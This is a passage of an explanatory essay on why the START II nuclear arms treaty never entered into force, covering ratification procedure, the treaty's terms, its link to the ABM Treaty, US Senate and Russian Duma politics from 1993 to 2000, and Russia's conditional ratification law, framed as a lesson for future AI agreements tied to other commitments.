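# Why START II Never Entered into Force, and What It Suggests for AI Agreements Tied to Other Commitments

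## START II, the ABM Treaty and how a treaty becomes binding

START II, the second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, was an agreement between the United States and Russia to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed it in Moscow on 3 January 1993. The US Senate approved it by 87 votes to 4 on 26 January 1996, according to *Nuclear Arms Control* (Woolf, 2006), a briefing for the US Congress. Russia's parliament approved it four years later, in April 2000, by 288 votes to 131 in the lower house, the Duma, and 122 to 15 in the upper house, the Federation Council, according to *Russian Ratification of START II* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 2000).

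Both legislatures had now approved the treaty, but it never entered into force (became legally binding), so neither country ever had to give up a warhead because of it. On 13 June 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 US-Soviet treaty limiting defences against long-range ballistic missiles. Russia announced the next day that it would no longer honour its START II commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance* (2022).

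Parliamentary approval did not bring START II into force, because one last legal step remained. Russia had made that step depend on American approval of a set of agreements signed in New York in 1997, most of them about missile defence, and the approval never came. This history is also relevant to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), because agreements about it may likewise depend on trade, chip exports or security commitments.

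### From signature to entry into force

Signing a major treaty does not yet bind a state to its main obligations. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that, where a treaty requires ratification, signing fixes the text and shows that the state is willing to continue the treaty-making process. In the meantime, the signatory has only a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

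The treaty then needs domestic approval. In the United States, the president sends it to the Senate, where the Committee on Foreign Relations considers it before the full chamber does. Senators vote on a resolution of ratification rather than on the treaty itself, and two thirds of those present and voting must support it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). This approval is the Senate's "advice and consent". If the committee takes no action, the treaty stays with it when a Congress ends, whereas an ordinary bill would lapse. A treaty can therefore wait for years without anyone rejecting it.

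In the United States, the president ratifies treaties, though people often say the Senate does. *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process* describes the Senate's consent as necessary for ratification but not sufficient, since the president may still decline to go ahead. Rynearson, who drafted treaty conditions for senators, adds that the Senate can attach conditions to its consent because it can refuse consent for any reason. Russia's procedure also allows conditions. Both houses of parliament pass a federal law on ratification, which the president then signs, and the law can specify when and how the government may proceed.

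Strictly speaking, ratification is an act between states. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codified much of the existing custom, defines it as the act by which a state establishes internationally its consent to be bound by a treaty. In a two-party treaty, the governments usually exchange formal documents called instruments of ratification. For the United States, the Secretary of State prepares the instrument, which reproduces most or all of the Senate's resolution, and affixes the Great Seal. Each government then checks that the other's action is consistent with its own, and if both are satisfied, they sign a record of the exchange. Any condition added by one legislature therefore comes before the other government at this point, if it has not already caused a dispute.

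Under Article VI of the *START II Treaty*, the treaty would enter into force on the day the two governments exchanged instruments of ratification, but not before START I, the 1991 treaty it built on, was in force. START I entered into force in December 1994, which left only the exchange, and that never took place. Under the Vienna Convention, countries are bound to perform a treaty once it is in force, so the votes in Washington and Moscow to approve START II did not oblige either country to make its cuts.

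START II never bound either country, except for one small provision that the two governments agreed to apply provisionally, that is, from the day of signature rather than from entry into force. It banned transferring heavy missiles to anyone else. The ban placed no burden on the United States, which had no such missiles, as the White House's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993) pointed out.

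Withdrawal is a separate procedure that applies only to a treaty already in force. A party may withdraw only as the treaty itself or the general law of treaties allows. Arms control treaties usually let a party leave without the other's agreement, as long as it gives notice and remains bound for a fixed period afterward. The length of that period is negotiable. START II and the ABM Treaty both set it at six months, while the US-Russian Moscow Treaty of 2002 set it at three, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START II* describes Russia's announcement of June 2002 as a withdrawal, but START II had never entered into force, so strictly speaking Russia had no treaty to withdraw from and no notice period to observe.

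A government can tie a treaty to something outside it through an entry condition or an exit condition. An entry condition is a requirement that must be met before the treaty can enter into force (lawyers call it a condition precedent). An exit condition is an event that gives a party a stated right to leave a treaty already in force. Russia's 2000 ratification law contained both. It withheld the exchange of instruments until the United States had approved the 1997 agreements, and it listed American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as grounds for leaving START II. An unmet entry condition keeps a treaty from operating at all, whereas an exit condition leaves it in force unless the event occurs and the party chooses to withdraw.

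Both are legal forms of issue linkage, the practice of making agreement on one matter depend on what happens in another. Linkage can succeed. Russia's parliament approved START I in November 1992 but refused to exchange instruments of ratification until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Woolf records that Ukraine, the last of the three, joined in December 1994, after two years of delay and in return for compensation and security assurances. The parties to START I then exchanged instruments immediately.

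### The terms of START II

START II set limits on the warheads carried by land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. The cuts were to come in two phases. Within seven years of START I's entry into force, each side was to reduce its deployed warheads to between 3,800 and 4,250. By 1 January 2003, each was to reduce them to between 3,000 and 3,500, with each government choosing its own level up to the maximum of 3,500. If the two countries agreed on a programme of assistance within a year of START II's entry into force, the final deadline would be brought forward to the end of 2000. The White House calculated that START I and START II together would reduce deployed strategic weapons by more than two thirds from their level in early 1993.

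The second phase also banned land-based missiles with MIRVs, meaning several warheads on one missile, each able to hit a different target. Such missiles worried planners on both sides because they are powerful and, in a fixed silo, vulnerable. An attacker that uses two warheads to destroy a silo holding a ten-warhead missile eliminates eight more warheads than it used, so in a crisis each side has a reason to fire first and to fear that the other will. If each missile carries only one warhead, the same attack uses two warheads to eliminate one, and the attacker no longer gains an advantage.

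The treaty went furthest on heavy ICBMs, which by then meant Russia's SS-18. START I required the destruction of half of the 308 former Soviet launchers for these missiles. START II required the elimination of every remaining SS-18 and the destruction or conversion of the other 154 launchers. Russia could convert 90 of the silos for smaller single-warhead missiles, but only after pouring five metres of concrete into the bottom of each and fitting a ring near the top that was too narrow for an SS-18. American inspectors would have had the right to check the work.

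Each side could keep some other missiles by "downloading" them, which means removing warheads from a missile and counting it at the lower number. The United States could cut its Minuteman III missiles to one warhead each and its submarine missiles from eight warheads to four. Russia could cut 105 of its 170 SS-19 missiles to one warhead each. The MIRV ban did not cover submarine missiles, but each side could have no more than 1,750 warheads on them.

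START II set the same ceilings for both countries but required a larger adjustment from Russia. Land-based multiple-warhead missiles were the core of the Russian force, while the United States relied more heavily on submarines. To stay near 3,500 warheads after scrapping those missiles, Russia would have had to build hundreds of new single-warhead ones.

START II set a fixed final deadline of 1 January 2003, so each year of delay in ratification left less time for dismantling. In 1997 the two governments agreed to move the deadline to the end of 2007.

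START II mentions the ABM Treaty only once, in a preamble passage recalling the two countries' existing undertakings, and its operative articles do not cover missile defence. Article VI makes START II depend on START I in two ways, as START II could not enter into force before START I and would remain in force only as long as START I did. The negotiators therefore knew how to make one treaty depend on another, but they did not make START II depend on the ABM Treaty, and Russia's parliament added that condition later.

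### The terms of the ABM Treaty

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Its central rule, Article I, barred each country from deploying a national missile defence, which is a system to protect a whole country from long-range missiles, or providing a base for one.

As a narrow exception, Article III allowed each side two defended areas with a radius of 150 kilometres, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Neither area could contain more than 100 interceptor missiles and 100 launchers. A 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one, which limited each country to 100 deployed interceptors in total. The Soviet Union kept its right to defend Moscow and the United States kept its right to defend a silo field, though each could switch once to the other type of area.

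Other articles blocked the obvious ways around these limits. The parties could not develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. They could not give other weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to stop strategic missiles, and they had to place new early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outwards. In its letter submitting the treaty to Nixon, the State Department (1972) explained that radars of the wrong type could become the base for a nationwide system even before any interceptors existed. But the treaty did not define a "strategic" missile, so the parties could still argue about defences against shorter-range missiles. Two of the 1997 agreements tried to settle this question.

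The ABM Treaty had no end date, but Article XV let either party leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The notice had to include a statement of those events. The supreme-interests test was a weak limit on withdrawal because the departing government judged its own interests, and the treaty provided for no court or panel to review the decision. START II contained the same clause almost word for word.

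### Why offence and defence are connected

Nuclear deterrence depends on the weapons a country could still launch after being attacked, and the attacker's missile defences reduce how many of those would reach their targets. When one country builds a defence, its adversary therefore usually has an incentive to build more offensive weapons to overwhelm it (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). For the same reason, a country is reluctant to reduce its weapons while the other side's defences may grow.

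A simple calculation with hypothetical figures shows why deep cuts make the problem worse. Suppose that 10% of a country's warheads survive a first strike and that it fires all of them in reply. The attacker has 100 interceptors, each of which is aimed at a different warhead and has an 80% chance of stopping it. If the original force had *N* warheads, where *N* is at least 1,000, the defence stops 80 on average regardless of *N*, and an average of 0.1*N* − 80 get through.

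| Warheads before the strike | Survive the strike | Stopped by the defence | Left to retaliate with | Share of survivors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 600 | 80 | 520 | 13% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The defence is the same in every row, but it stops 80 of the 300 surviving warheads when a country starts with 3,000, and 80 of the 100 when it starts with 1,000. Without any defence, going from 3,000 warheads to 1,000 would reduce the retaliatory force by two thirds, from 300 to 100. With the defence, the same cut reduces it by about 91%, from 220 to 20. The calculation also quantifies the arms-race argument. When only one warhead in ten survives, a country needs 800 more to make up for the 80 intercepted.

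The result is sensitive to the first assumption. If 30% of warheads survive, perhaps because many are on submarines at sea, a force of 1,000 still has 220 left after interception, and the defence looks much less threatening. Decoys would also help the retaliating side. START II would have had opposing effects. Single-warhead missiles are less tempting targets, so a larger share might survive, but Russia would have given up putting multiple warheads on its land-based missiles, which is among the cheapest ways to overwhelm a defence. Still, a smaller force loses a larger share of its retaliation to any given defence, and a government planning cuts ten years ahead has to consider the defences its rival might have by then. Woolf reports this fear among Duma members, some of whom wanted certainty about the ABM Treaty before Russia reduced its forces.

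The connection predates Russia's use of it in the 1990s. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty together with an Interim Agreement, a five-year restriction on offensive missile launchers that could enter into force only if the ABM Treaty did. On 9 May 1972, 17 days before the signing, the American delegation declared that failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive arms within five years could jeopardise American supreme interests and would be a basis for leaving the ABM Treaty. Article XV allows withdrawal only over events related to the treaty's subject matter, so the declaration makes sense only if that subject matter included offensive weapons.

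Russia's law of 2000 reversed the same argument, making the end of limits on defence a reason to abandon limits on offence. Missile defence had its own treaty, with separate ratification and withdrawal, and the United States could lawfully leave it without taking any action under START II. But the two subjects were linked, because the number of warheads Russia could safely give up depended in part on how many the United States could intercept.

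## 1993–1997: delay, and the agreements added in New York

START II could not enter into force before START I, which did so only on 5 December 1994. This delay used up nearly two of the ten years the negotiators had allowed for the cuts. The US Senate then took another year, mostly because of disputes over other legislation. Yeltsin sent the treaty to the Duma in June 1995, but the deputies had still not voted on it more than three years later (Carnegie Endowment 1998).

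### The Senate's year of delay

Few senators opposed START II, but a dispute over another bill delayed it. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to reorganise the State Department and the agencies around it. His bill would have abolished three of those agencies, including the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. On 1 August 1995 its supporters won 55 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate, according to Voteview's *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 345*. The committee then suspended much of its normal business, including work on START II and 18 nominations for ambassador.

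Helms settled with the Democratic senator John Kerry on 7 December. Their written terms, printed in the Congressional Record (1995), called for $1.7 billion of savings over five years but no longer forced any agency to close. They also provided that the Senate would take up START II after passing the bill and before the session ended. The committee approved the treaty by 18 votes to 0 on 12 December.

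A second dispute followed immediately. Strom Thurmond, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, announced that he would block any time limit on the START II debate until the White House supported the annual defence bill, which required a national missile defence by 2003. Thurmond did not object to START II itself. He complained that the administration, by claiming that the bill endangered the treaty, was handing out "prepackaged Christmas presents for the Russian opponents of START II" (Congressional Record, 1995). President Bill Clinton vetoed the bill on 28 December, arguing that its missile defence plans conflicted with the ABM Treaty and jeopardised Russian ratification of START II. Politicians in Washington were therefore arguing about the link between START II and the ABM Treaty more than four years before Russia wrote it into law.

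On 26 January 1996 the Senate approved START II by 87 votes to 4, in its next recorded vote after passing a revised defence bill that Clinton had agreed to sign. The roll call in the Congressional Record (1996) confirms the date, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrongly gives as September. John Ashcroft, Helms, James Inhofe and Robert Smith voted against. Inhofe objected that Clinton had accepted Russia's link between START II and the ABM Treaty, and that America would have to go without defences in exchange for the cuts (Congressional Record, 1996).

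The Senate attached eight conditions, which bound the president, and twelve declarations, which only stated the Senate's intentions. The resolution, published with the *START II Treaty*, carefully separated START II from missile defence. Under condition 2, ratifying START II did not oblige the United States to accept any change to the ABM Treaty or extension of it, and both countries kept their existing rights under that treaty, including the right to withdraw. Condition 3 barred Russia from making the exchange of ratification instruments depend on American money. Under condition 7, START II would not bind the United States until the Duma had acted and the treaty had entered into force. If the treaty never entered into force, the president could not cut below the levels planned under START I without first consulting the Senate and certifying that the cuts served national security.

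Declaration 9 attracted less notice but proved more important. It called for any later agreement that materially changed START II, including its timetable, to be submitted to the Senate for approval. Within fourteen months, Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed to change the timetable.

### What the Duma objected to

The Russian elections of December 1995 made approval harder. By Inhofe's count, the Communists held 157 seats in the new Duma and the party aligned with Yeltsin held 55. Many deputies disliked START II because they saw it as a symbol of Yeltsin's foreign policy, but they also had specific objections. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* details these.

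Their first concern was the ban on land-based MIRVs, which mainly affected Russia and did not apply to American submarine missiles. A 1996 report for the Communist deputies criticized the treaty for largely preserving the existing structure of the American arsenal. Russia would also have to retire its older single-warhead missiles and submarines as they aged. Unless it built new ones, its strategic force could fall to around 1,500 warheads, less than half the START II ceiling.

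Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the Duma's defence committee, estimated in 1996 that Russia would need 500 to 700 new single-warhead missiles to reach the ceiling, at a cost of $40–50 billion including silos and infrastructure. Rokhlin came to oppose ratification and had reason to choose a high figure, but the Congressional Research Service also put the requirement at several hundred missiles.

The downloading rules caused further resentment. A country could generally remove no more than four warheads from a missile. Most American land-based missiles with multiple warheads carried three, so the United States could remove two to meet the treaty's limit of one and keep the missiles. Most Russian ones carried ten, and removing four would still leave six, so Russia had to destroy them. A special exception let it keep 105 SS-19s. If the treaty later collapsed, the United States could put its stored warheads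 back on its missiles. Two Russian critics estimated that it could return about 2,000.

Yeltsin's ministers accepted that Russia was poor but argued that this was a reason to ratify. Russian forces would shrink with or without a treaty, they said, and only START II would make American forces shrink too. Vladimir Lukin, chair of the Duma's international affairs committee and a former ambassador to Washington, warned in January 1996 that without ratification the United States would keep more than 8,000 warheads and Russia would become a second-rate nuclear power.

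The main disagreement was over whether Russia had a cheaper way to keep up with the United States. Opponents of START II believed it could do so by extending the life of its SS-18s and putting three warheads on its new SS-27 missile, which the treaty would limit to one. But the factory that built the SS-18s was now in independent Ukraine, so replacing them would require a new plant. Many supporters conceded that START II favoured the United States and hoped to correct this in a third treaty, START III. Opponents replied that the United States, having obtained the terms it wanted, might never agree to one.

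### How START II became leverage

These objections concerned the treaty's own terms, but during 1996 deputies increasingly tied the treaty to the plan to admit Central and Eastern European countries to NATO. As a military reason for the link, Rokhlin pointed out that short-range nuclear weapons based in new member states could hit targets that only long-range weapons had been able to reach before, and Russia's conventional forces were too weak to offset a larger NATO. Military leaders raised the same concern at a closed parliamentary hearing before the presidential election that summer. According to a Russian television report cited by the Jamestown Foundation, no candidate except Yeltsin wanted responsibility for the treaty before the vote.

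Bargaining also contributed to the delay. In October 1996 the US defence secretary, William Perry, went to the Duma to argue for ratification and got a strongly negative response. A month later Lukin said that the Duma would not rush to ratify while NATO prepared to expand and the United States planned a national missile defence (Kudrik 1996). In January he had presented ratification as the way to keep parity with the United States. The numbers behind that argument had not changed by November, so his new position seems to reflect a judgement about when to ratify and what to ask for in return, more than a reassessment of the cuts.

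American officials saw no link between NATO's plans and START II, and most of them thought deputies had made one to gain leverage. Conditions for doing so were good. After January 1996 the original treaty needed nothing more from the Senate, and it would remove the Russian missiles that most worried American planners. Delay cost the Duma little in the short run. Deputies also had few other ways to influence NATO policy. When NATO and Russia signed a cooperation agreement, the Founding Act, in May 1997, neither legislature could expect a vote on it, because the governments treated it as a political commitment and not as a treaty. Bunn and Rhinelander (1997), in *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control*, observed that the Act reduced the deputies' hostility only slightly. (Rhinelander had been legal adviser to the American delegation that negotiated the ABM Treaty.)

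The separate effect of NATO enlargement is hard to establish. Gennady Seleznyov, the Communist speaker of the Duma, told an American visitor in May 1998 that Russia would have ratified START II if NATO had not expanded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Growth Blamed for Treaty Inaction*. But Seleznyov had an interest in blaming NATO, and the complaints about cost and land-based missiles would have remained without enlargement. Deputies also used the treaty in other disputes. In December 1995, Thurmond listed American policy in Bosnia among the Russian excuses for opposing it, and in 1998 Yevgeny Primakov, then foreign minister, reportedly warned that proposed US sanctions on Russian firms selling missile technology to Iran would delay approval. Helms and Thurmond had used START II in much the same way, but other American politicians could settle their demands within months.

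### The Helsinki summit

Clinton and Yeltsin met in Helsinki in March 1997 and tried to answer the Duma's main complaints together. The texts they issued on 21 March appear in the Arms Control Association's *Joint Statements of the Helsinki Summit*.

To reduce the cost to Russia, they agreed to move the START II deadline to the end of 2007 and outlined a START III treaty with a ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads. At that level Russia could match the United States while building far fewer new missiles. But Russian experts thought the ceiling was still too high. Bunn and Rhinelander reported that it would have to fall to perhaps 1,000 to 1,500 warheads to solve Russia's budget problem, and they did not expect the Pentagon to agree to that soon.

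Many deputies wanted START III because they did not trust START II on its own, but the promised talks on START III would begin only once START II was in force. The Duma therefore had to accept a treaty it disliked before its government could formally negotiate the one meant to fix it.

The presidents reaffirmed the ABM Treaty and told their negotiators to finish the rules separating permitted missile defences from prohibited ones. Clinton and Yeltsin did not settle their dispute over NATO enlargement. RFE/RL (1997) reported from Helsinki that Clinton said enlargement would go ahead at the alliance's Madrid summit in July and that Yeltsin called it a mistake. Clinton did repeat NATO's assurance that it had no intention, plan or reason to station nuclear weapons in new member states.

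### The New York agreements, document by document

Foreign ministers signed the resulting texts in New York on 26 September 1997. Only the United States and Russia signed the START II texts, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also signed the ones on the ABM Treaty. The State Department described the START II texts as a way to improve the chances of Russian ratification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *State Department on Signing of Two Arms Control Accords* (1997). The full texts are in the Arms Control Association's *Special Section*.

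The START II Protocol moved the interim deadline from 5 December 2001 to 31 December 2004, and the final deadline from 1 January 2003 to 31 December 2007. Russia wanted the extra time because most of the missiles it had to destroy would reach the end of their service lives by 2007 anyway, so the treaty would add little to its costs. The United States accepted the delay to improve the chances of a favourable vote in the Duma. A separate joint statement also let the United States wait until the end of 2007 to remove warheads from its Minuteman III missiles.

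**The letters on early deactivation** limited what the United States had conceded. In them, Primakov and the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, agreed that by 31 December 2003 both countries would disable every missile due for elimination, by removing its warheads or by another agreed method. This applied to the American MX and to Russia's SS-18 and SS-24. The most threatening missiles would thus be out of action only a year after the original deadline, while Russia would have four more years to complete the costly dismantling. Primakov added that Russia expected START III, its main demand, to be in force "well in advance" of the 2003 date. Albright's reply took note of this without accepting it as an obligation.

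**The memorandum on succession** named Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine as successors to the Soviet Union in the ABM Treaty with the United States. Together they would have the rights of one party, with a single defended area and no more than 15 launchers at test ranges. According to an Arms Control Association fact sheet, Russia needed the arrangement because some of its missile defence facilities were now outside its borders. The other three governments regarded membership as a mark of independence, and the United States wanted all four bound by the treaty's limits.

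**The two demarcation statements** addressed the ABM Treaty's failure to define a "strategic" missile. The United States was developing theatre defences, meant to protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles, and wanted assurance that the treaty allowed them. Russia feared that the same systems, placed near its territory or off its coast, could intercept its long-range missiles. The negotiators divided defences by interceptor speed.

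| | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed | Up to 3 km per second | Above 3 km per second |
| Fastest target allowed in tests | 5 km per second | 5 km per second |
| Longest target range allowed in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Legal effect | A system that keeps to the limits complies with the ABM Treaty | No automatic approval; each government judges its own systems |
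| American systems concerned | Patriot PAC-3, THAAD, Navy Area Defense | Navy Theater Wide |

The test limits work indirectly, by capping the speed of target missiles at 5 km per second, while warheads from intercontinental missiles travel at roughly 7. A military that has never tested its interceptors against such fast targets has less reason to rely on them in a nuclear war, and its adversary has less to fear from them.

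The first statement gave the United States the legal certainty it wanted for slower interceptors. The second was a looser compromise. It banned space-based interceptors, and space-based lasers or similar devices that could replace them, but it set no maximum speed for interceptors on land, at sea or in the air. Russia got general principles instead, including a promise that neither side would deploy theatre defences that posed "a realistic threat" to the other's strategic forces. At Helsinki the two governments had also said they had no plans for land- or air-based interceptors faster than 5.5 km per second or sea-based ones faster than 4.5, but this did not prevent either from changing its plans later.

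A companion agreement provided for annual exchanges of data on theatre defences and advance notice of some tests. The demarcation statements could take effect only when the succession memorandum did, and all five governments had to approve the memorandum. If the Senate rejected it, the rules on interceptors could not take effect either.

### Two versions of the treaty

The Protocol created a problem unrelated to missile defence. In January 1996 the Senate had approved a treaty with a deadline of 1 January 2003, but the Duma would now consider one with a deadline of 31 December 2007. The Senate's resolution lists three attached texts as parts of START II, all from 1993, whereas the Russian ratification law of 2000, as published by the Acronym Institute, also includes the 1997 Protocol. If the two governments had exchanged instruments of ratification on that basis, they would have taken on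 different obligations.

Clinton could not remove the mismatch on his own. Article III of the Protocol made the Protocol subject to ratification, and declaration 9 had called for changes of this kind to go back to the Senate. Even if the Duma had approved START II without mentioning the ABM Treaty, the amended treaty would have needed a second two-thirds vote in the Senate.

That vote might have been easy on its own, since 87 senators had already accepted the same cuts on a faster schedule. But the presidents had agreed at Helsinki that the Duma would act first. The administration also planned to send the Protocol to the Senate in a package with the ABM agreements once Russia had ratified, White House official Robert Bell said in September 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Sign START II Accords; Yeltsin Pushes for Treaty*. Bunn and Rhinelander already expected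 Republicans hostile to the ABM Treaty to block those agreements.

The new documents did not immediately persuade the Duma either. When Primakov and the defence minister, Igor Sergeyev, briefed leading deputies ten days before the signing, the Communist leader Gennady Zyuganov said he was still unconvinced, and Rokhlin said ratification would complete the ruin of the Russian army. Lukin was more receptive, and most observers still expected a vote by early 1998. Yeltsin resubmitted START II, now with the Protocol, in April 1998.

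## 1998–2000: Russia ratifies with conditions

When Yeltsin resubmitted START II in April 1998, his relations with the Duma were getting worse. That month he forced the deputies to accept Sergei Kiriyenko as prime minister, and many of them responded by ignoring his other priorities, including the treaty. The organisers of a June briefing on START II expected more than 150 deputies, but fewer than 50 came, according to the Congressional Research Service.

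Prospects improved in September, when Primakov became prime minister of a coalition government that the Communists and their allies supported. In December, the Carnegie Endowment reported that the Duma, the ministries and the president's office had begun drafting a new ratification bill together, because Yeltsin's own seemed to have no chance. The new bill was named after Lukin and Roman Popkovich, who had succeeded Rokhlin as chair of the defence committee. Popkovich opposed START II as it stood but thought conditions in the ratification law could address his concerns.

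The PIR Center, a Russian research organisation, published the draft on 9 December 1998. The draft already contained the final law's entry condition, tied to the 1997 New York agreements, and its exit condition, tied to the ABM Treaty. Cerniello warned in *Duma Drafts Resolution Then Postpones Vote on START II* that the entry condition could cause a serious delay, because leading Republican senators had already said they opposed the missile defence texts.

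### The postponed votes

Most commentators expected the Duma to approve the treaty on 18 or 25 December 1998, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *START Vote Delayed Over Iraq* (1999). The Communists had already delayed the debate once because they wanted a law on funding the nuclear forces first. On 16 December, the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes on Iraq. Russia recalled its ambassador from Washington, and the Duma postponed the vote. Its first deputy speaker, Vladimir Ryzhkov, had warned in February that American strikes on Iraq would end the treaty's chances, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Lawmaker Ties START II Ratification to Iraq*. Albright had planned to open START III negotiations in Moscow in January, but the United States then dropped that plan.

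Duma leaders tried again in March 1999. Only the president could submit a ratification bill, so they sent the Lukin–Popkovich draft to Yeltsin, who was to return it as a presidential bill with almost no changes. They scheduled the vote for 2 April, but the Duma cancelled the debate after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in late March.

The air strikes explain the timing of both postponements, but the treaty may have lacked a majority anyway. Shortly before the bombing of Yugoslavia, Alexander Pikayev, a researcher at the Carnegie Moscow Center, estimated the Duma vote in *START II As A Victim Of Sexual Scandal In Moscow* (1999; the scandal involved Russia's prosecutor general). He counted about 140 firm votes for the treaty, 65 to 70 probable ones and some 15 sympathetic independents, or 220 to 225 in all. Ratification needed 226, so the treaty depended on at least a few Communists, and Pikayev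 put its chances at even or worse. On 8 December 1999 the Duma postponed the treaty again, with no new air campaign to explain the decision. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Postpones START II Vote Again* attributed the repeated withdrawals to insufficient support.

### The votes of April 2000

Parliamentary elections later that month produced a Duma majority in favor of the treaty. *Arms Control after START II* (Woolf and Goldman, 2001), another briefing for Congress, reports that parties associated with Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, won control of the chamber. Yeltsin resigned on 31 December and named Putin acting president. Putin won the presidential election in March 2000 and immediately pressed the new Duma to ratify.

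The Duma debated START II in closed session on 14 April, and Putin appeared unexpectedly to argue for it. Deputies first approved the 1997 agreements on missile defence. They then approved START II by 288 votes to 131, with 4 abstentions and 27 deputies absent, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Delay Forced on US NMD Decision* (2000). That was 62 more than the treaty needed. The Communists and their Agrarian allies were the only factions to oppose it. Zyuganov, the Communist leader, had called ratification "national treason" two days earlier.

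The case for the treaty had changed little since Yeltsin's ministers first made it, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Duma Approves START II, Implications Unclear* judged Putin's arguments no more compelling than earlier ones. The Duma's new membership therefore explains the result better than persuasion does. Sergei Ivanov, the head of the Security Council, also saw the vote chiefly as evidence that Putin had consolidated power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russians Ratify Arms Control Pact* (2000).

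The Federation Council approved the law on 19 April by 122 votes to 15, with 7 abstentions, and Putin signed it on 4 May. *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved* (Bleek, 2000) described the signing as the official ratification of the treaty. This completed Russia's domestic procedure, but the two countries still had to exchange instruments of ratification, and the new law specified when the Russian government could do so.

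### Article 9: the entry condition

Article 9 of the Russian ratification law, translated in the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification*, set the condition for bringing the treaty into force. Russia could exchange instruments of ratification only after the United States had completed its ratification of START II and five of the 1997 texts: the Protocol, the succession memorandum, the two demarcation statements and the companion agreement on theatre defences.

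The Protocol needed a Senate vote in any case, and Article 9 added four texts on missile defence to that vote. If the Senate rejected any one of them, or the president never submitted it, START II could not enter into force.

The condition protected Russia from having to make its cuts before the United States acted. But it had no time limit, and Putin had no power to waive it. Woolf and Goldman concluded that if the Senate approved the Protocol alone, the Russian parliament would have to change the law before START II could enter into force.

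Even if the United States had approved all five texts, it could still have withdrawn from the ABM Treaty.

By 2000 the condition was also out of date. Woolf and Goldman trace it to the concerns of 1998, when Russia valued the demarcation statements for assuring it that American theatre defences would not threaten its long-range missiles. In January 1999 the United States announced that it would seek changes to the ABM Treaty to build a national missile defence. Russian officials soon worried far more about that system, which the demarcation statements did not cover. Yet the 2000 law kept essentially the same entry condition as the December 1998 draft.

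The drafting history partly explains the wording of Russia's condition. In 1999 the bill depended on a deal between the government and a hostile Duma, and Pikayev warned that anything beyond minor changes would break the deal. Putin's supporters had votes to spare, so they were under less pressure to keep the old wording, but they may have expected to bargain over it later. Woolf and Goldman thought Russia might agree to drop the succession and demarcation texts from the condition if the United States accepted limits on its national missile defence and stayed in the ABM Treaty.

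### Article 2: the exit condition

Article 2 listed six "extraordinary events" that would give Russia the right to withdraw from START II. The second was American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty or a breach of it. The others covered most of the remaining complaints deputies had raised since 1995. They included a dangerous build-up by nuclear powers outside START II, the deployment of nuclear weapons in new NATO member states, and interference with Russia's early-warning system. Russia could also cite economic or technical events that made it impossible to carry out the treaty.

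Unlike the US Senate's resolution, the Russian law did not separate binding conditions from declarations, and Article 2 was as much a part of it as Article 9. Woolf and Goldman called the provision on the ABM Treaty a "non-binding amendment", which is misleading about its place in the law.

Article 2 of Russia's ratification law allowed Russia to leave START II but did not require it to. If one of the listed events occurred, Article 3 required the president to try to remove the threat, consult both houses of parliament and then decide what to do about the treaty. The president could therefore have kept Russia in START II even after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty.

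Article 2 also added little to Russia's rights under international law, because START II's withdrawal clause already let each party judge when extraordinary events justified leaving. In Article 2, Russia announced in advance that it would count the end of the ABM Treaty as such an event. American officials rejected any formal link between the two treaties.

A third provision, Article 4, set a deadline of 31 December 2003 for START III, a new treaty with lower limits, more freedom for Russia to choose the structure of its forces, and a bar on quickly returning stored warheads to missiles. If the two countries missed the deadline, Russia's president had to consult parliament and "take decisions" about START II. Albright had declined in 1997 to promise START III by that date, so the Duma created its own opportunity for Russia to reconsider START II.

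| | Article 9 | Article 2 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Entry condition | Exit condition | Review date |
| What set it off | The United States had not ratified the 1997 texts | The United States left or breached the ABM Treaty, or one of five other events occurred | No START III treaty by the end of 2003 |
| Consequence | Russia could not exchange instruments | Russia could withdraw on six months' notice | The president consulted parliament and decided what to do |
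| Main weakness | No hold over American policy once START II was in force | No treaty to leave until START II was in force | No required outcome |

Putin's threat in the Duma went much further than the law. He said that if the United States destroyed the ABM Treaty, Russia would leave START II and the whole system of treaties limiting strategic and conventional weapons. According to the Russian news agency Interfax, he added that Russia might reconsider its commitments on tactical nuclear weapons. Article 2 of the law covered only START II, so the rest of the threat was backed only by Putin's word. He repeated the threat to American journalists in June 2001.

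### Why Russia ratified

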